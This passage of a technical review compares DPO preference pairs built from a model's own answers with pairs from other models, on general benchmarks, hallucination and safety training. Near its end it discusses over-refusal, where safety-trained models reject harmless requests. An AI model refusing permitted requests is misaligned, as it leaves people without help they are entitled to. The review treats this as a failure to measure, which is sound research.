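because the quality terms cancel. Say A's answers are worth 5 points, B's are worth 8, and the bonus is 1. B then gains 9 points from its own answers and 5 from A's, a difference of 4, although authorship accounts for only 1 of those points. A gains 6 from its own answers and 8 from B's, a difference of −2. The two differences add up to 2, which is twice the bonus. A team that trained only the better model, B, would greatly overestimate the value of a model's own answers.

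### A near-tie on general instructions

Li and Khashabi's study comes closest to meeting the listed criteria. They trained each model with DPO for one epoch on either its own answers or a dataset's stored answers, with the same prompts, number of pairs and loss, and used one reward model as the judge. The stored answers in UltraFeedback came from 17 models, from GPT-4 to small early models such as Alpaca-7B. Those in HelpSteer2, a second public dataset, came from a few larger models and from human writers. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, in percent, and the average score on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and instruction-following.

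| Pairs used | Tulu 3 SFT model, AlpacaEval | Tulu 3 SFT model, benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 59.7 | 24.4 | 60.9 |
| UltraFeedback, stored answers | 14.2 | 60.0 | 27.9 | 61.7 |
| UltraFeedback, own answers | 15.2 | 59.7 | 27.3 | 62.1 |
| HelpSteer2, stored answers | 14.7 | 59.9 | 24.8 | 61.5 |
| HelpSteer2, own answers | 15.3 | 60.2 | 25.1 | 61.8 |

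On AlpacaEval, the models' own answers gave the higher win rate in three of the four comparisons, but by less than one point each time. A win rate of 27% on 805 prompts has a sampling error of up to about 1.6 points, so these differences are within sampling error. Neither source was consistently better on the individual benchmarks. After training on HelpSteer2's prompts, Llama scored 3.1 points higher on IFEval with the stored answers, whereas the Tulu 3 model scored 3.0 points higher with its own. Training on UltraFeedback's prompts lowered the Tulu 3 model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about five points with either set of answers.

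The test departs from the list because its own-answer pairs contain the best and worst of several samples, while UltraFeedback's pairs contain two existing answers. This difference should have favored the models' own answers, so the tie is a little more surprising.

Li and Khashabi's tuning also differs. After an initial search, they used β = 0.1 and the same learning rate for every run. These settings may suit one source of answers better than the other, and they acknowledge that other settings might have changed the result.

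That possibility is worth taking seriously because Sun and colleagues, who used a different judge and a smaller β, found that the earlier Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about six points higher when trained on its own answers than on other models' answers. Their training also had a larger effect overall, while neither source added more than 3.5 points to Llama's score here. If training hardly improves a model, the choice of source has little room to affect the results. This applies especially to Llama on HelpSteer2, where neither source added even one point.

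### Mathematics and code against open-ended tasks

A model's own answers and other models' answers can perform equally well overall but differ on particular kinds of prompts. Li and Khashabi expected a model's own answers to help most where an answer is objectively right or wrong, and the two sources to be about equal on open-ended tasks. Earlier work had found PPO's largest advantage over DPO on grade-school mathematics, and in Tang and colleagues' experiments, online training had its smallest lead on general chat prompts.

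GPT-4o-mini sorted AlpacaEval's 805 prompts into 16 categories, and the results were compared in four of them. Llama did better in mathematics and coding when trained on its own answers than on other models' answers, but worse in creative writing and recommendations.

The 16 categories average only about 50 prompts each. The last column of the table estimates how many prompts would be needed for a gap of the observed size to pass the usual 95% test. The estimate assumes that both versions of the model win about 27% of comparisons and that their results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5.

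| Category | Lead of own answers over stored answers, in points | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | +7.0 | 150 |
| Mathematics | +5.7 | 230 |
| Recommendations | −3.3 | 700 |
| Creative writing | −2.9 | 930 |

The coding category would have to be three times the average size, and creative writing would need more prompts than the whole benchmark contains. The prediction was for no difference on open-ended tasks, so the losses there go beyond it, but they could easily be noise.

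The gains in mathematics and coding are more believable because Li and Khashabi predicted them, rather than finding them by searching through 16 categories. Longer answers didn't increase the lead, so length doesn't seem to explain it. But AlpacaEval's judge only chooses between two answers, without checking whether either is correct, and none of the eight other benchmarks is a dedicated test of mathematics or coding. Problems with automatic checkers would have tested the idea better.

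Plausibly, a model's own failed solutions contain the mistakes it actually makes, so training it to reject them corrects those mistakes. A story or a travel recommendation has many good answers, and a pool of 17 models will include kinds that a single model rarely writes. The experiment does not test this explanation. Still, an automatic checker makes pairs from the model's own answers easy to make in mathematics and coding, so fairly weak evidence may be enough to justify using them there.

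### Swapping answers between models across languages

*CroCo* comes close to the swap between two models but runs it in only one direction. The experiment started with 20,000 prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, machine-translated into six other European languages. EuroLLM-9B wrote 64 answers to each prompt in each language, and a reward model whose preference training data was all in English scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the answer whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average for that prompt became the rejected one.

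The researchers then trained EuroLLM-9B in the same way on answers from aya-3B, a multilingual model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows average scores on EuroEval, a collection of knowledge, reading and language tests, after DPO on one language at a time and on all seven together.

| Language | Before DPO | Own answers, one language | aya-3B's answers, one language | Own answers, all languages | aya-3B's answers, all languages |
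|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 65.0 | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.1 | 66.7 |
| Dutch | 68.0 | 68.2 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 67.3 |
| English | 56.8 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 57.2 | 56.4 |
| French | 52.2 | 52.7 | 52.3 | 53.0 | 52.2 |
| German | 47.4 | 48.4 | 47.7 | 48.5 | 47.9 |
| Italian | 54.3 | 57.9 | 53.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Spanish | 51.8 | 50.5 | 52.0 | 52.6 | 52.1 |

EuroLLM's own answers did better in five of the seven languages, in both single-language and joint training. The average lead was only 0.6 points in single-language training and 0.2 in joint, and the single-language lead disappears when Italian is excluded.

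Most of the Italian lead comes from one test, the Italian version of MMLU, where EuroLLM scored 62.0 when trained on its own answers and 52.4 when trained on aya-3B's. Joint training on its own answers also gave 52.4. A Spanish knowledge test showed a gap about as large in the other direction, with EuroLLM scoring 63.7 with aya-3B's answers and 53.1 with its own. A ten-point change on a single test can easily produce an average difference of this size.

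*CroCo* attributes the result to the source of the answers rather than their quality, but the reward model gave aya-3B's answers lower scores in every language, so source and quality changed together. The experiment measured $G_{BB} - G_{BA}$, which combines the bonus for own answers with the difference in quality. It did not include the reverse test, training aya-3B on EuroLLM's answers. If aya-3B still learned more from its own weaker answers, that would be good evidence that authorship matters.

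The sampling temperatures also differed, at 0.7 for EuroLLM and 0.1 for aya-3B, so aya-3B's answers to a given prompt were probably more alike, with less contrast in each pair. EuroEval is also not very sensitive to preference training. On an open-ended benchmark with the stronger of two judges, training EuroLLM on its own answers raised its win rate against the starting model to between 54% and 58%, depending on the language. The researchers didn't report the swap on that benchmark, where a difference might have been easier to see.

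The source of the answers mattered far more for supervised fine-tuning than for DPO. Fine-tuning EuroLLM on only the best answer to each prompt, one language at a time, lowered its score by an average of 0.8 points when the answers were its own and 4.7 points when they were aya-3B's. DPO on aya-3B's answers left the average almost unchanged. Imitating a weaker model's best answers makes a model worse, but DPO mainly uses the difference between two answers, so it can use a weaker model's answers without the same harm.

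### Vision-language models

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, make a much stronger claim, that on-policy data are the key to stopping models from describing things that aren't in an image. They define on-policy by an answer's probability under the reference model, as *P2-DPO* does, so GPT-4V can write an answer that later becomes on-policy, as long as the model first learns to produce it. Their method does this in four steps:

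1. LLaVA-1.5 answers 4,800 prompts about images.
2. GPT-4V finds the errors in each answer and rewrites the wrong sentences with as few changes as possible.
3. LLaVA gets two epochs of supervised fine-tuning on the corrected answers and on stored good answers to the same prompts.
4. The fine-tuned model gets four epochs of DPO, with the corrected and stored answers as chosen and LLaVA's original answers as rejected. Extra loss terms encourage it to use the image and stop the chosen answers from becoming less likely.

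Yang and colleagues tested the third step by leaving it out. The table gives the percentage of answers with hallucinations on AMBER. The last row shows what the rate would be if the reductions from fine-tuning alone and from DPO alone added up.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 31.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 21.4 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
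| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Sum of the separate reductions | 11.1 | 17.1 |

Fine-tuning before DPO roughly halved the hallucination rate compared with DPO alone. But fine-tuning on corrected answers also helps by itself, and for the smaller model the combined result is about what two independent improvements would give, so it isn't evidence that fine-tuning made DPO work better. For the larger model, the combination beat the sum of the two separate improvements by about four points, so fine-tuning may have helped DPO in that case.

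The test also changes the amount of training, since the full method adds two epochs on the good answers at 20 times the DPO learning rate. A fairer control would give the model the same extra training without making its chosen answers more likely before DPO, either by fine-tuning after DPO or by fine-tuning on other good answers of the same quality.

Yang and colleagues' theoretical argument that DPO can't learn very unlikely answers is essentially the one in *P2-DPO* and has the same flaw. Their own measurements also count against it. On 200 heavily corrected answers, DPO alone moved the 7-billion-parameter model an average KL divergence of 0.039 per token from its starting point. After fine-tuning, DPO moved it only 0.025 from the fine-tuned model. DPO therefore changed the model at least as much when the chosen answers were supposedly unlearnable. Fine-tuning itself produced a much larger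 shift of 0.276.

Yang and colleagues also compare published methods. RLAIF-V, which uses two answers from the starting model in each pair, had a hallucination rate of 16.2% with the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. Three methods that used a stored or corrected answer for at least one side of the pair had rates between 32% and 36%, and a fourth had a rate of 24.5%. This comparison fails most of the checks on the list because the methods differed in their judges, losses and number of examples (6,000 to 21,500), and RLAIF-V also updated its model several times.

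The hallucination rate is lower partly because the model is more cautious. The full method reduced the share of relevant objects that the smaller model mentioned from 51.6% to 47.9%. But DPO alone reduced it to 48.0%, so caution can't explain why fine-tuning first worked better.

Zhao and Li's experiment, also on LLaVA, tests more directly whether it matters who wrote the answers. Pairs of the model's own samples had only a modest advantage over pairs with stored good answers, and the model clearly learned from the latter too.

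### Strong results without the model's own answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that DPO can learn from pairs written by two models weaker than the one being trained, which is evidence that it doesn't need the model's own answers. For about 265,000 prompts from Tulu 3's preference data, a small model wrote every chosen answer and an even smaller model from the same family wrote every rejected one. The researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, so no judge compared the two. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model on the pairs. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks.

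| Source of chosen answers | Source of rejected answers | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tulu 3 SFT model after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tulu 3's original data | Tulu 3's original data | – | 63.0 |

The best of these datasets raised the score by 6.2 points, although the model that wrote its chosen answers was about as good as the model in training. Chosen answers from a much weaker model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, still raised the score by two points. The original Tulu 3 data, with answers from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o, did no better than the best weak pairs.

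By the checklist, the comparison with the original data is good but not perfect. The prompts were the same apart from some duplicates, and both sets used DPO. The researchers tuned the settings for their own data but compared the result with the already released Tulu 3 model. The answers in their data were also longer, averaging 709 tokens for the chosen ones and 777 for the rejected ones, compared with about 440 for both in the original data. Without AlpacaEval, the 0.4-point lead almost disappears. None of this undermines the main result that pairs from other, fairly weak models can be very useful.

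The labels don't explain the result either. When GPT-4o relabeled the best dataset, it agreed with the assumption about model size on 80.5% of pairs, and training on its labels gave a score of 62.9. The recipe also worked with a different starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, raising its average from 50.0 to 55.0. Training on that model's original preference data gave 54.8.

A simpler experiment shows how DPO can push a model past both answers in its training pairs. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, so that almost every word became a heading. DPO had trained the model to use more headings, without stopping at the three in the preferred answers. The same effect is useful when the preferred answers differ in having better reasoning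 rather than more formatting.

### Whether own answers would do better still

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* doesn't test pairs in which the trained model wrote both answers. Its closest test trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With 50,000 prompts, its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. In another test, the same model reached 64.5 after training on UltraFeedback pairs, filtered to keep only answers from models clearly weaker than Llama-3.2-3B. The two tests used different prompts, so their results are best treated as another tie. The gains were probably small because the model had already been through extensive post-training.

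The mathematical model in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* suggests when own answers might be worse. A student and two teachers each sort points into two classes, and each is represented by a direction in a space with many dimensions. The correct labels come from another direction, the truth. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines between the truth and the student, the better teacher and the weaker teacher. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it towards that teacher and away from the weaker one. The student starts to improve if

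$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c-e_r\rangle.$$

Here $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the errors of the three unit vectors, meaning their components perpendicular to the truth. The left side is the useful signal, which is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other. The right side measures whether training would reinforce the student's existing errors. It is usually close to zero in high dimensions, because unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular there. For a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

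If the student instead supplies the better answers itself, $e_c = e_0$, so preferring those answers reinforces the student's errors. If the weaker teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's, the condition reduces to $-\alpha_r(1-\alpha_0^2) > 0$, which is false for any teacher better than chance. The pairs can still help if the weaker teacher makes similar mistakes, because moving away from its answers then removes some of the student's own mistakes. For the 80% student and the 60% teacher, the cosine between their errors would have to exceed 0.24. A smaller model from the same family could well meet that threshold.

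This suggests that when the chosen answer is the model's own, a rejected answer from a closely related model may work better than one from an unrelated model. But the setting is very different from a language model, and it doesn't cover a judge that picks the better of two samples.

Other models' answers don't always help, either. The researchers built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Scores after DPO generally rose with the difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers, then levelled off once the difference reached about 0.55 points. Two datasets made the Tulu 3 SFT model worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers suspect that both answers were so much better than the Tulu model's own that rejecting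 one of them trained the Tulu model to avoid good behaviour.

OLMo 3's preference data draw heavily on other models' answers, which also suggests that such answers remain good enough for current open models. But this isn't a controlled comparison, so it can't show how OLMo 3 would have done with pairs of its own answers.

In a direct comparison, the Tulu 3 SFT model would write both answers to each of the same 265,000 prompts. If the difference in quality matters most, the model's own samples could differ enough. With eight samples per prompt and a perfect judge, a gap of 0.55 points between the best and worst answers requires a standard deviation of only about 0.19 points among the model's answers. With two samples, it requires about 0.49. Researchers could then match the gap and average quality across the two sources and test whether it still matters which model wrote the answers.

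## Pairs for safety training

The choice of model to write the answers usually made only a few points' difference on general tasks, but safety training may be an exception. In one experiment with six models, the rate of compliance with harmful requests varied by about 40 points depending on how researchers composed the pairs.

*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes the typical safety pair as one in which the rejected answer contains harmful material and the chosen answer is a refusal. Refusals are very repetitive. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 harmful requests began with the same few words, while the most common opening for ordinary requests appeared in about 1% of answers. DPO can therefore lower the loss on a safety pair by making a few opening words more likely. If the two answers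 have different authors, DPO can also lower the loss by favouring one author's writing habits, which may have nothing to do with safety.

### How authorship gives the label away

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much a single habit reveals. Suppose one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one. A share $p_c$ of the first model's answers and a share $p_r$ of the second's have some feature, such as a bulleted list. A classifier that sees only this feature, and guesses when both answers or neither have it, picks out the chosen answer with probability

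$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If a feature appears in 70% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones, it predicts the chosen answer correctly 75% of the time, with ties broken at random. A majority vote over five independent features of that strength would be right 90% of the time. Adding pairs doesn't remove these cues, because the same writing habits appear in all of them. If one model writes both answers under the same settings, the feature is equally common in both and predicts nothing unless the judge favours it. *Icon²* (2025) warns that using different system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's request) or temperatures for the two answers can bring such cues back.

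These cues can keep the model from learning what the pairs are meant to show about harm. Once style alone has given a pair a margin of 3, the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, so further training on it adds little.

Curci and colleagues tested this on general skills. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 SFT model gained 4.8 points from a dataset of answers written by many authors and judged by a language model. When a larger model wrote every chosen answer and a smaller one wrote every rejected answer, the average change was −0.1 points. For one such pair of models, a classifier using only formatting perfectly separated chosen from rejected answers to mathematics problems.

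*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* had reported large gains from the same recipe, so the recipe evidently works for some models and not others. Authorship cues probably explain only part of the failure here. Drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average for three of four trained models, but by at most 1.2 points.

### Seven ways of composing safety pairs

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test for safety. They fine-tuned six base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from SafeRLHF, a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They then built pairs in seven ways for the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts and ran three epochs of DPO on each set.

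In three of the sets, the rejected answer was always the trained model's own. The chosen answer came from GPT-4o, a larger open model, or the dataset's human-preferred answers. In three other sets, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool. The pool held the trained model's own samples, answers from all six models in the study, or answers from those six and five stronger models. The last set used the dataset's original pairs with their human labels.

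The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests for which GPT-4o gave the model's answer the worst of five harm scores.

| Pairs | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's chosen answer over own answer | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 57 |
| GPT-4o's answer over own answer | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 54 |
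| Larger model's answer over own answer | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 55 |
| Best and worst from six models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28 |
| Best and worst from eleven models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
| Dataset's pairs with human labels | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 26 |
| Best and worst of own answers | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14 |

Every model had the lowest rate, or tied for the lowest within sampling error, when trained on its own answers. Repeating the experiment with prompts from Anthropic's dataset of harmful requests led to the same conclusion.

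Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of the one-sided pairs to superficial cues. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. It fell slowly when the chosen answers were the model's own. A linear classifier separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own with almost no overlap in scores, but the scores of chosen and rejected answers overlapped much more when the model had written both. Across all models and datasets, compliance was lowest when the classifier separated chosen from rejected answers moderately well. Answers that are very hard to separate may differ too little in safety for the model to learn from them.

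Separability is ambiguous evidence, though, because a refusal should be easy to tell from a harmful answer. A better test would be whether a classifier can identify the author of equally safe answers.

Training on pairs that set the dataset's chosen answer against the model's own had led to 51% compliance. The researchers also tried removing three possible cues from these pairs, one at a time. Matching the average length of chosen and rejected answers gave 49%, deleting stray formatting marks gave 60%, and keeping only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%. With 100 test prompts, each rate has a sampling error of about five points, so none of these controls clearly changed the result.

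Wang and colleagues measured general ability on separate copies of the models, trained on pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts. Each model's average scores on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning were within about two points of each other. These scores support the near-tie on general tasks but don't show how safety training affected the models' usefulness.

### Cues or wrong labels

Poor labels could explain much of the same pattern. In the three one-sided sets, no judge compared the two answers, and each answer's label depended only on its source. The models had already trained on SafeRLHF, so some of their own answers were probably safe, but all of them were labeled as rejected. If both answers refuse, training on the pair lowers the probability of the model's own refusal. If only the model's answer refuses, training on the pair teaches the model to comply.

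The dataset's original pairs show that using answers from other models is not a problem in itself. Other models wrote both answers in each pair, but all six trained models complied less than they did with one-sided pairs. Humans judged the original pairs, and the same group of models wrote both the chosen and rejected answers, so either difference could explain the improvement. Using a reward model to choose between the trained model's answer and GPT-4o's would help separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues describe this variant, but their full table of results omits it.

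The best evidence for training a model on its own answers is the comparison with the two mixed pools, because a reward model labelled all three sets. The average rate was 14% with the model's own answers, 22% with the eleven-model pool and 28% with the six-model pool. This advantage is real but much smaller, and for three of the six trained models it was only two or three percentage points over the eleven-model pool.

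### Earlier results on SafeRLHF

Xu and colleagues found in 2024 that training on a model's own answers could make DPO-trained models much safer. They started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. In each SafeRLHF pair, they preferred the more helpful answer if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Some runs began with extra fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers. Iterative DPO started from the model with this extra fine-tuning. In each round, the model wrote new answers, a learned reward model labelled them, and the latest model became the reference.

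The safety rate is the percentage of answers that SafeRLHF's evaluation model classified as safe. The helpfulness score is relative to Beaver, a model released by the dataset's creators.

| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca fine-tuning only | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO on stored pairs | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| Safe-answer fine-tuning, then DPO on stored pairs | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8 | +2.46 |
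| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8 | −2.86 |
| DPO on own answers, round 1 | 86.7 | −3.22 |
| DPO on own answers, round 2 | 99.7 | −3.27 |
| DPO on own answers, round 3 | 99.9 | −3.26 |
| DPO on own answers, round 4 | 99.9 | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5 | +1.69 |
| Safe-answer fine-tuning, then PPO | 99.6 | +4.47 |

Xu and colleagues credit a smaller mismatch between the model and the pairs for the rise from 55.4% to 71.8%. But fine-tuning on safe answers also teaches safety directly. Their final comparison lists a fine-tuned Llama 2, apparently this same model, with a safety rate of 52.1% before DPO, 10.5 points above the Alpaca model. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the fine-tuning.

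Training on the model's own answers brought the rate to 86.7% in one round, but the source of the labels had also changed. Training on carefully filtered stored pairs reached 95.8% without any new answers, a rate that training on the model's own answers exceeded only after a second round.

The safety rate also doesn't reflect a large loss of helpfulness. After three rounds, the DPO model was as safe as the PPO models, but it scored 7.7 points lower on helpfulness than the PPO model with the same preliminary fine-tuning. DPO can avoid this loss, since one run on filtered stored pairs scored +2.46. Its helpfulness fell when Xu and colleagues also removed pairs in which both answers were safe, the only pairs that rewarded helpfulness. Under the same filter, PPO's helpfulness dropped to −8.04, and the model often declined to answer.

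### Newer evidence for and against own answers

Zhang and colleagues, who counted the refusal openings, confirm a modest advantage for training on a model's own answers. Each model wrote 50 answers per prompt, and separate reward and cost models helped select a safe and helpful one as the chosen answer. The baseline used SafeRLHF's stored pairs for the same kind of prompts. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after further fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

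| Model | Stored pairs | Own answers | Stored pairs, after further fine-tuning | Own answers, after further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 75.4 | 71.3 |
| Alpaca 7B | 66.3 | 58.1 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 7.6 | 3.5 | 48.5 | 45.8 |

Alpaca gained the most from the new pairs, but an Alpaca model had also written the stored pairs, so those were already close to on-policy for it. The selection rule therefore probably explains more of the gain than which model wrote the pairs.

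*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the video company Bilibili, supports the case against using refusals written by outside authors. The team first paired human-written refusals with unsafe answers from their own 1.9-billion-parameter model. After training on these pairs, the model refused too often and forgot earlier skills. The team then used a system prompt to get the model to write the refusals itself. They report that this avoided both problems, but give no figures. Different system prompts can introduce cues of their own, but the refusals were at least in language the model was likely to use.

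One-sided pairs can also work. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) paired refusals written by Gemini with unsafe answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On prompts about a demographic group left out of training, DPO raised the share of harmful requests that the model resisted from 32% to 73%. The pairs were all labeled correctly, with a successful refusal chosen over an unsafe answer, which fits the idea that wrong labels caused much of the trouble in *More is Less*.

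Safety training can also fail when the pairs come from the model's own answers. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters that was trained with DPO to prefer its own refusals to its own harmful answers. DPO ranked almost every training pair correctly, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The chosen answers' average log-ratio was about 8.5, which means a typical refusal had become about 5,000 times as probable. If a refusal's probability started at one in a billion, it would still be only five in a million after training. Supervised fine-tuning on refusals mixed with helpful answers did get the model to refuse harmful requests.

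Changing the loss can matter as much as changing the source of the answers. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) put more emphasis on the first tokens of the answers in SafeRLHF's stored pairs, which raised Mistral's safety rate from 45.2% to 82.1%. A refusal usually differs from a harmful answer within its first few words, so training on later tokens may do little to change which one the model starts to write.

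Current recipes still sample safety pairs from the model itself, but filter them. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four answers per prompt, scoring them with a safety judge and dropping pairs in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) samples eight answers per prompt and discards prompts whose answers are all safe or all unsafe.

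### What to measure besides the safety rate

A model that refuses every request has a perfect safety rate, so developers also need to measure over-refusal, which *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes as rejecting harmless requests that look unsafe. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO on pairs chosen by a standard sampling method reached 100% safety, but accuracy on an over-refusal test fell as low as 52%. *More is Less* does not test for over-refusal, so its safest models may also refuse harmless requests most often.

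The rate of safe responses to harmful requests and the rate of wrongful refusals of harmless ones should both be measured on enough prompts. Menezes and colleagues used 218 harmful requests and 184 harmless ones for their final model. It handled 97.2% of the harmful requests safely, with a 95% interval of 94.1% to 98.7%, and wrongly refused 9.2% of the harmless ones. The same safety-trained model should also be tested for ordinary helpfulness, since scores from a copy trained on other data don't show how much safety training reduced it.

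The judge has to assess what an answer contains, not just whether it includes a stock refusal phrase. When Wang and colleagues counted every answer without such a phrase as a failure, Mistral v0.3 failed on 68% of harmful requests after training on its own answers, although GPT-4o rated only 3% of its answers as fully compliant. The choice of measure also changes the ranking of training sources. When judged by phrases, training on the eleven-model pool did at least as well as training on each model's own answers for all six models. A language-model judge can also fail to give a score. Menezes and colleagues' judge refused to score two of six safety questions regardless of the answer, so developers should report how many answers went unscored.

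Developers also need to retest safety after any later training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning Mistral on ordinary instructions raised its rate of harmful answers from almost zero to more than 70%, whichever pairs it had learned from. Later preference training can also weaken safety, though to a lesser extent. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that DPO on general chat preferences lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 9.1 points in one version of a model and 6.8 in another. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports more encouraging results for models that act as agents, but developers can't assume that either result will apply to a new model.

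## Mixing and reweighting pairs from both sources

A team can use pairs from both sources. Stored pairs need no sampling and can contain answers the model couldn't write, while the model's own answers show what it currently gets wrong. Sun and colleagues got Zephyr's best result by using off-policy pairs first and on-policy pairs second. Other methods combine the two in a single training run by changing either the data or the loss.

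### Pooling whole pairs

The simplest method is SimpleMix, which Li and Khashabi tested in the same experiments as training on each source alone. It draws each training pair with equal probability from the stored dataset or from a set of pairs of the model's own answers. Both answers in a pair come from the same source, and the DPO loss stays the same. For 60,000 pairs, the model answers only about 30,000 prompts, which requires about half as much sampling and scoring as a dataset made entirely of its own answers.

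On UltraFeedback, SimpleMix raised the Tulu 3 SFT model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval to 20.6%, compared with 14.2% when trained only on stored pairs and 15.2% when trained only on its own. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 29.4% with SimpleMix, compared with 27.9% and 27.3%, respectively. The Tulu 3 gain is well beyond sampling error, but the Llama gain isn't. Li and Khashabi report an average gain of 6.0 points over the single sources, but that figure matches their results only for the Tulu 3 model. For Llama, the average gain over both datasets is 3.0 points.

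The Tulu 3 model's average on eight other benchmarks was also about a point higher with the mix. Half of that lead comes from the MMLU score, which fell by about five points after training on either source alone but hardly changed with the mix. It's hard to see why two datasets that each lower the score wouldn't lower it when combined, so the drops may be specific to those training runs.

Li and Khashabi then varied the share of on-policy pairs while keeping the total number fixed. An even split of on-policy and off-policy pairs gave the highest win rate for both models.

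Li and Khashabi suspected that the stored answers help by adding variety, but making Llama's own samples more varied brought no such gain. They conclude that variety is useful only if quality holds up, and point out that the average reward was −3.4 for the mix but −9.4 for Llama's samples at a temperature of 1. These figures are hard to compare because Llama's samples in the mix probably scored much higher than −9.4, perhaps due to a lower temperature. If that half of the mix had averaged −9.4, the stored half would have needed to average +2.7, yet even the best group of chosen answers in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* averaged only −0.9 under the same reward model.

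The filtering tests give better evidence that quality matters. Choosing UltraFeedback pairs by total reward beat choosing them by likelihood under the starting model, dissimilarity or reward gap at every share tested except 50%. Mixing the best 40% with an equal number of the model's own pairs also beat mixing in unfiltered data. This suggests that good stored answers are more useful than ones that are likely under the starting model. However, the likelihood filter summed log-probabilities over the whole answer, which favours short answers, so an average per token would have been a fairer test.

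None of this explains why adding the model's own answers to a stored dataset improves results when training on those answers alone does no better than training on the dataset alone. Li and Khashabi attribute the improvement to the two sources helping with different tasks, but their evidence comes from small groups of prompts. Another possibility is that each source has quirks that separate its chosen answers from its rejected ones. Mixing would dilute these quirks while keeping the preferences that both sources share.

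### Pairing the model's answer with another model's

One-sided pairs combine a response from the model being trained with one from another source. They can pair a good answer that the model couldn't have written with a mistake that it does make. The risk is that the source of a response can be enough to identify which one is preferred, as in safety training.

*AIR* (2025) tested both possibilities on the Tulu 3 SFT model. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and other open models wrote four more. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored the answers from 0 to 9. Each dataset had 30,000 pairs, and the distribution of score gaps was the same across datasets. Training on pairs with one answer from each source, where either could win, beat training on purely off-policy pairs by 1.4 points on average and purely on-policy pairs by 2.6.

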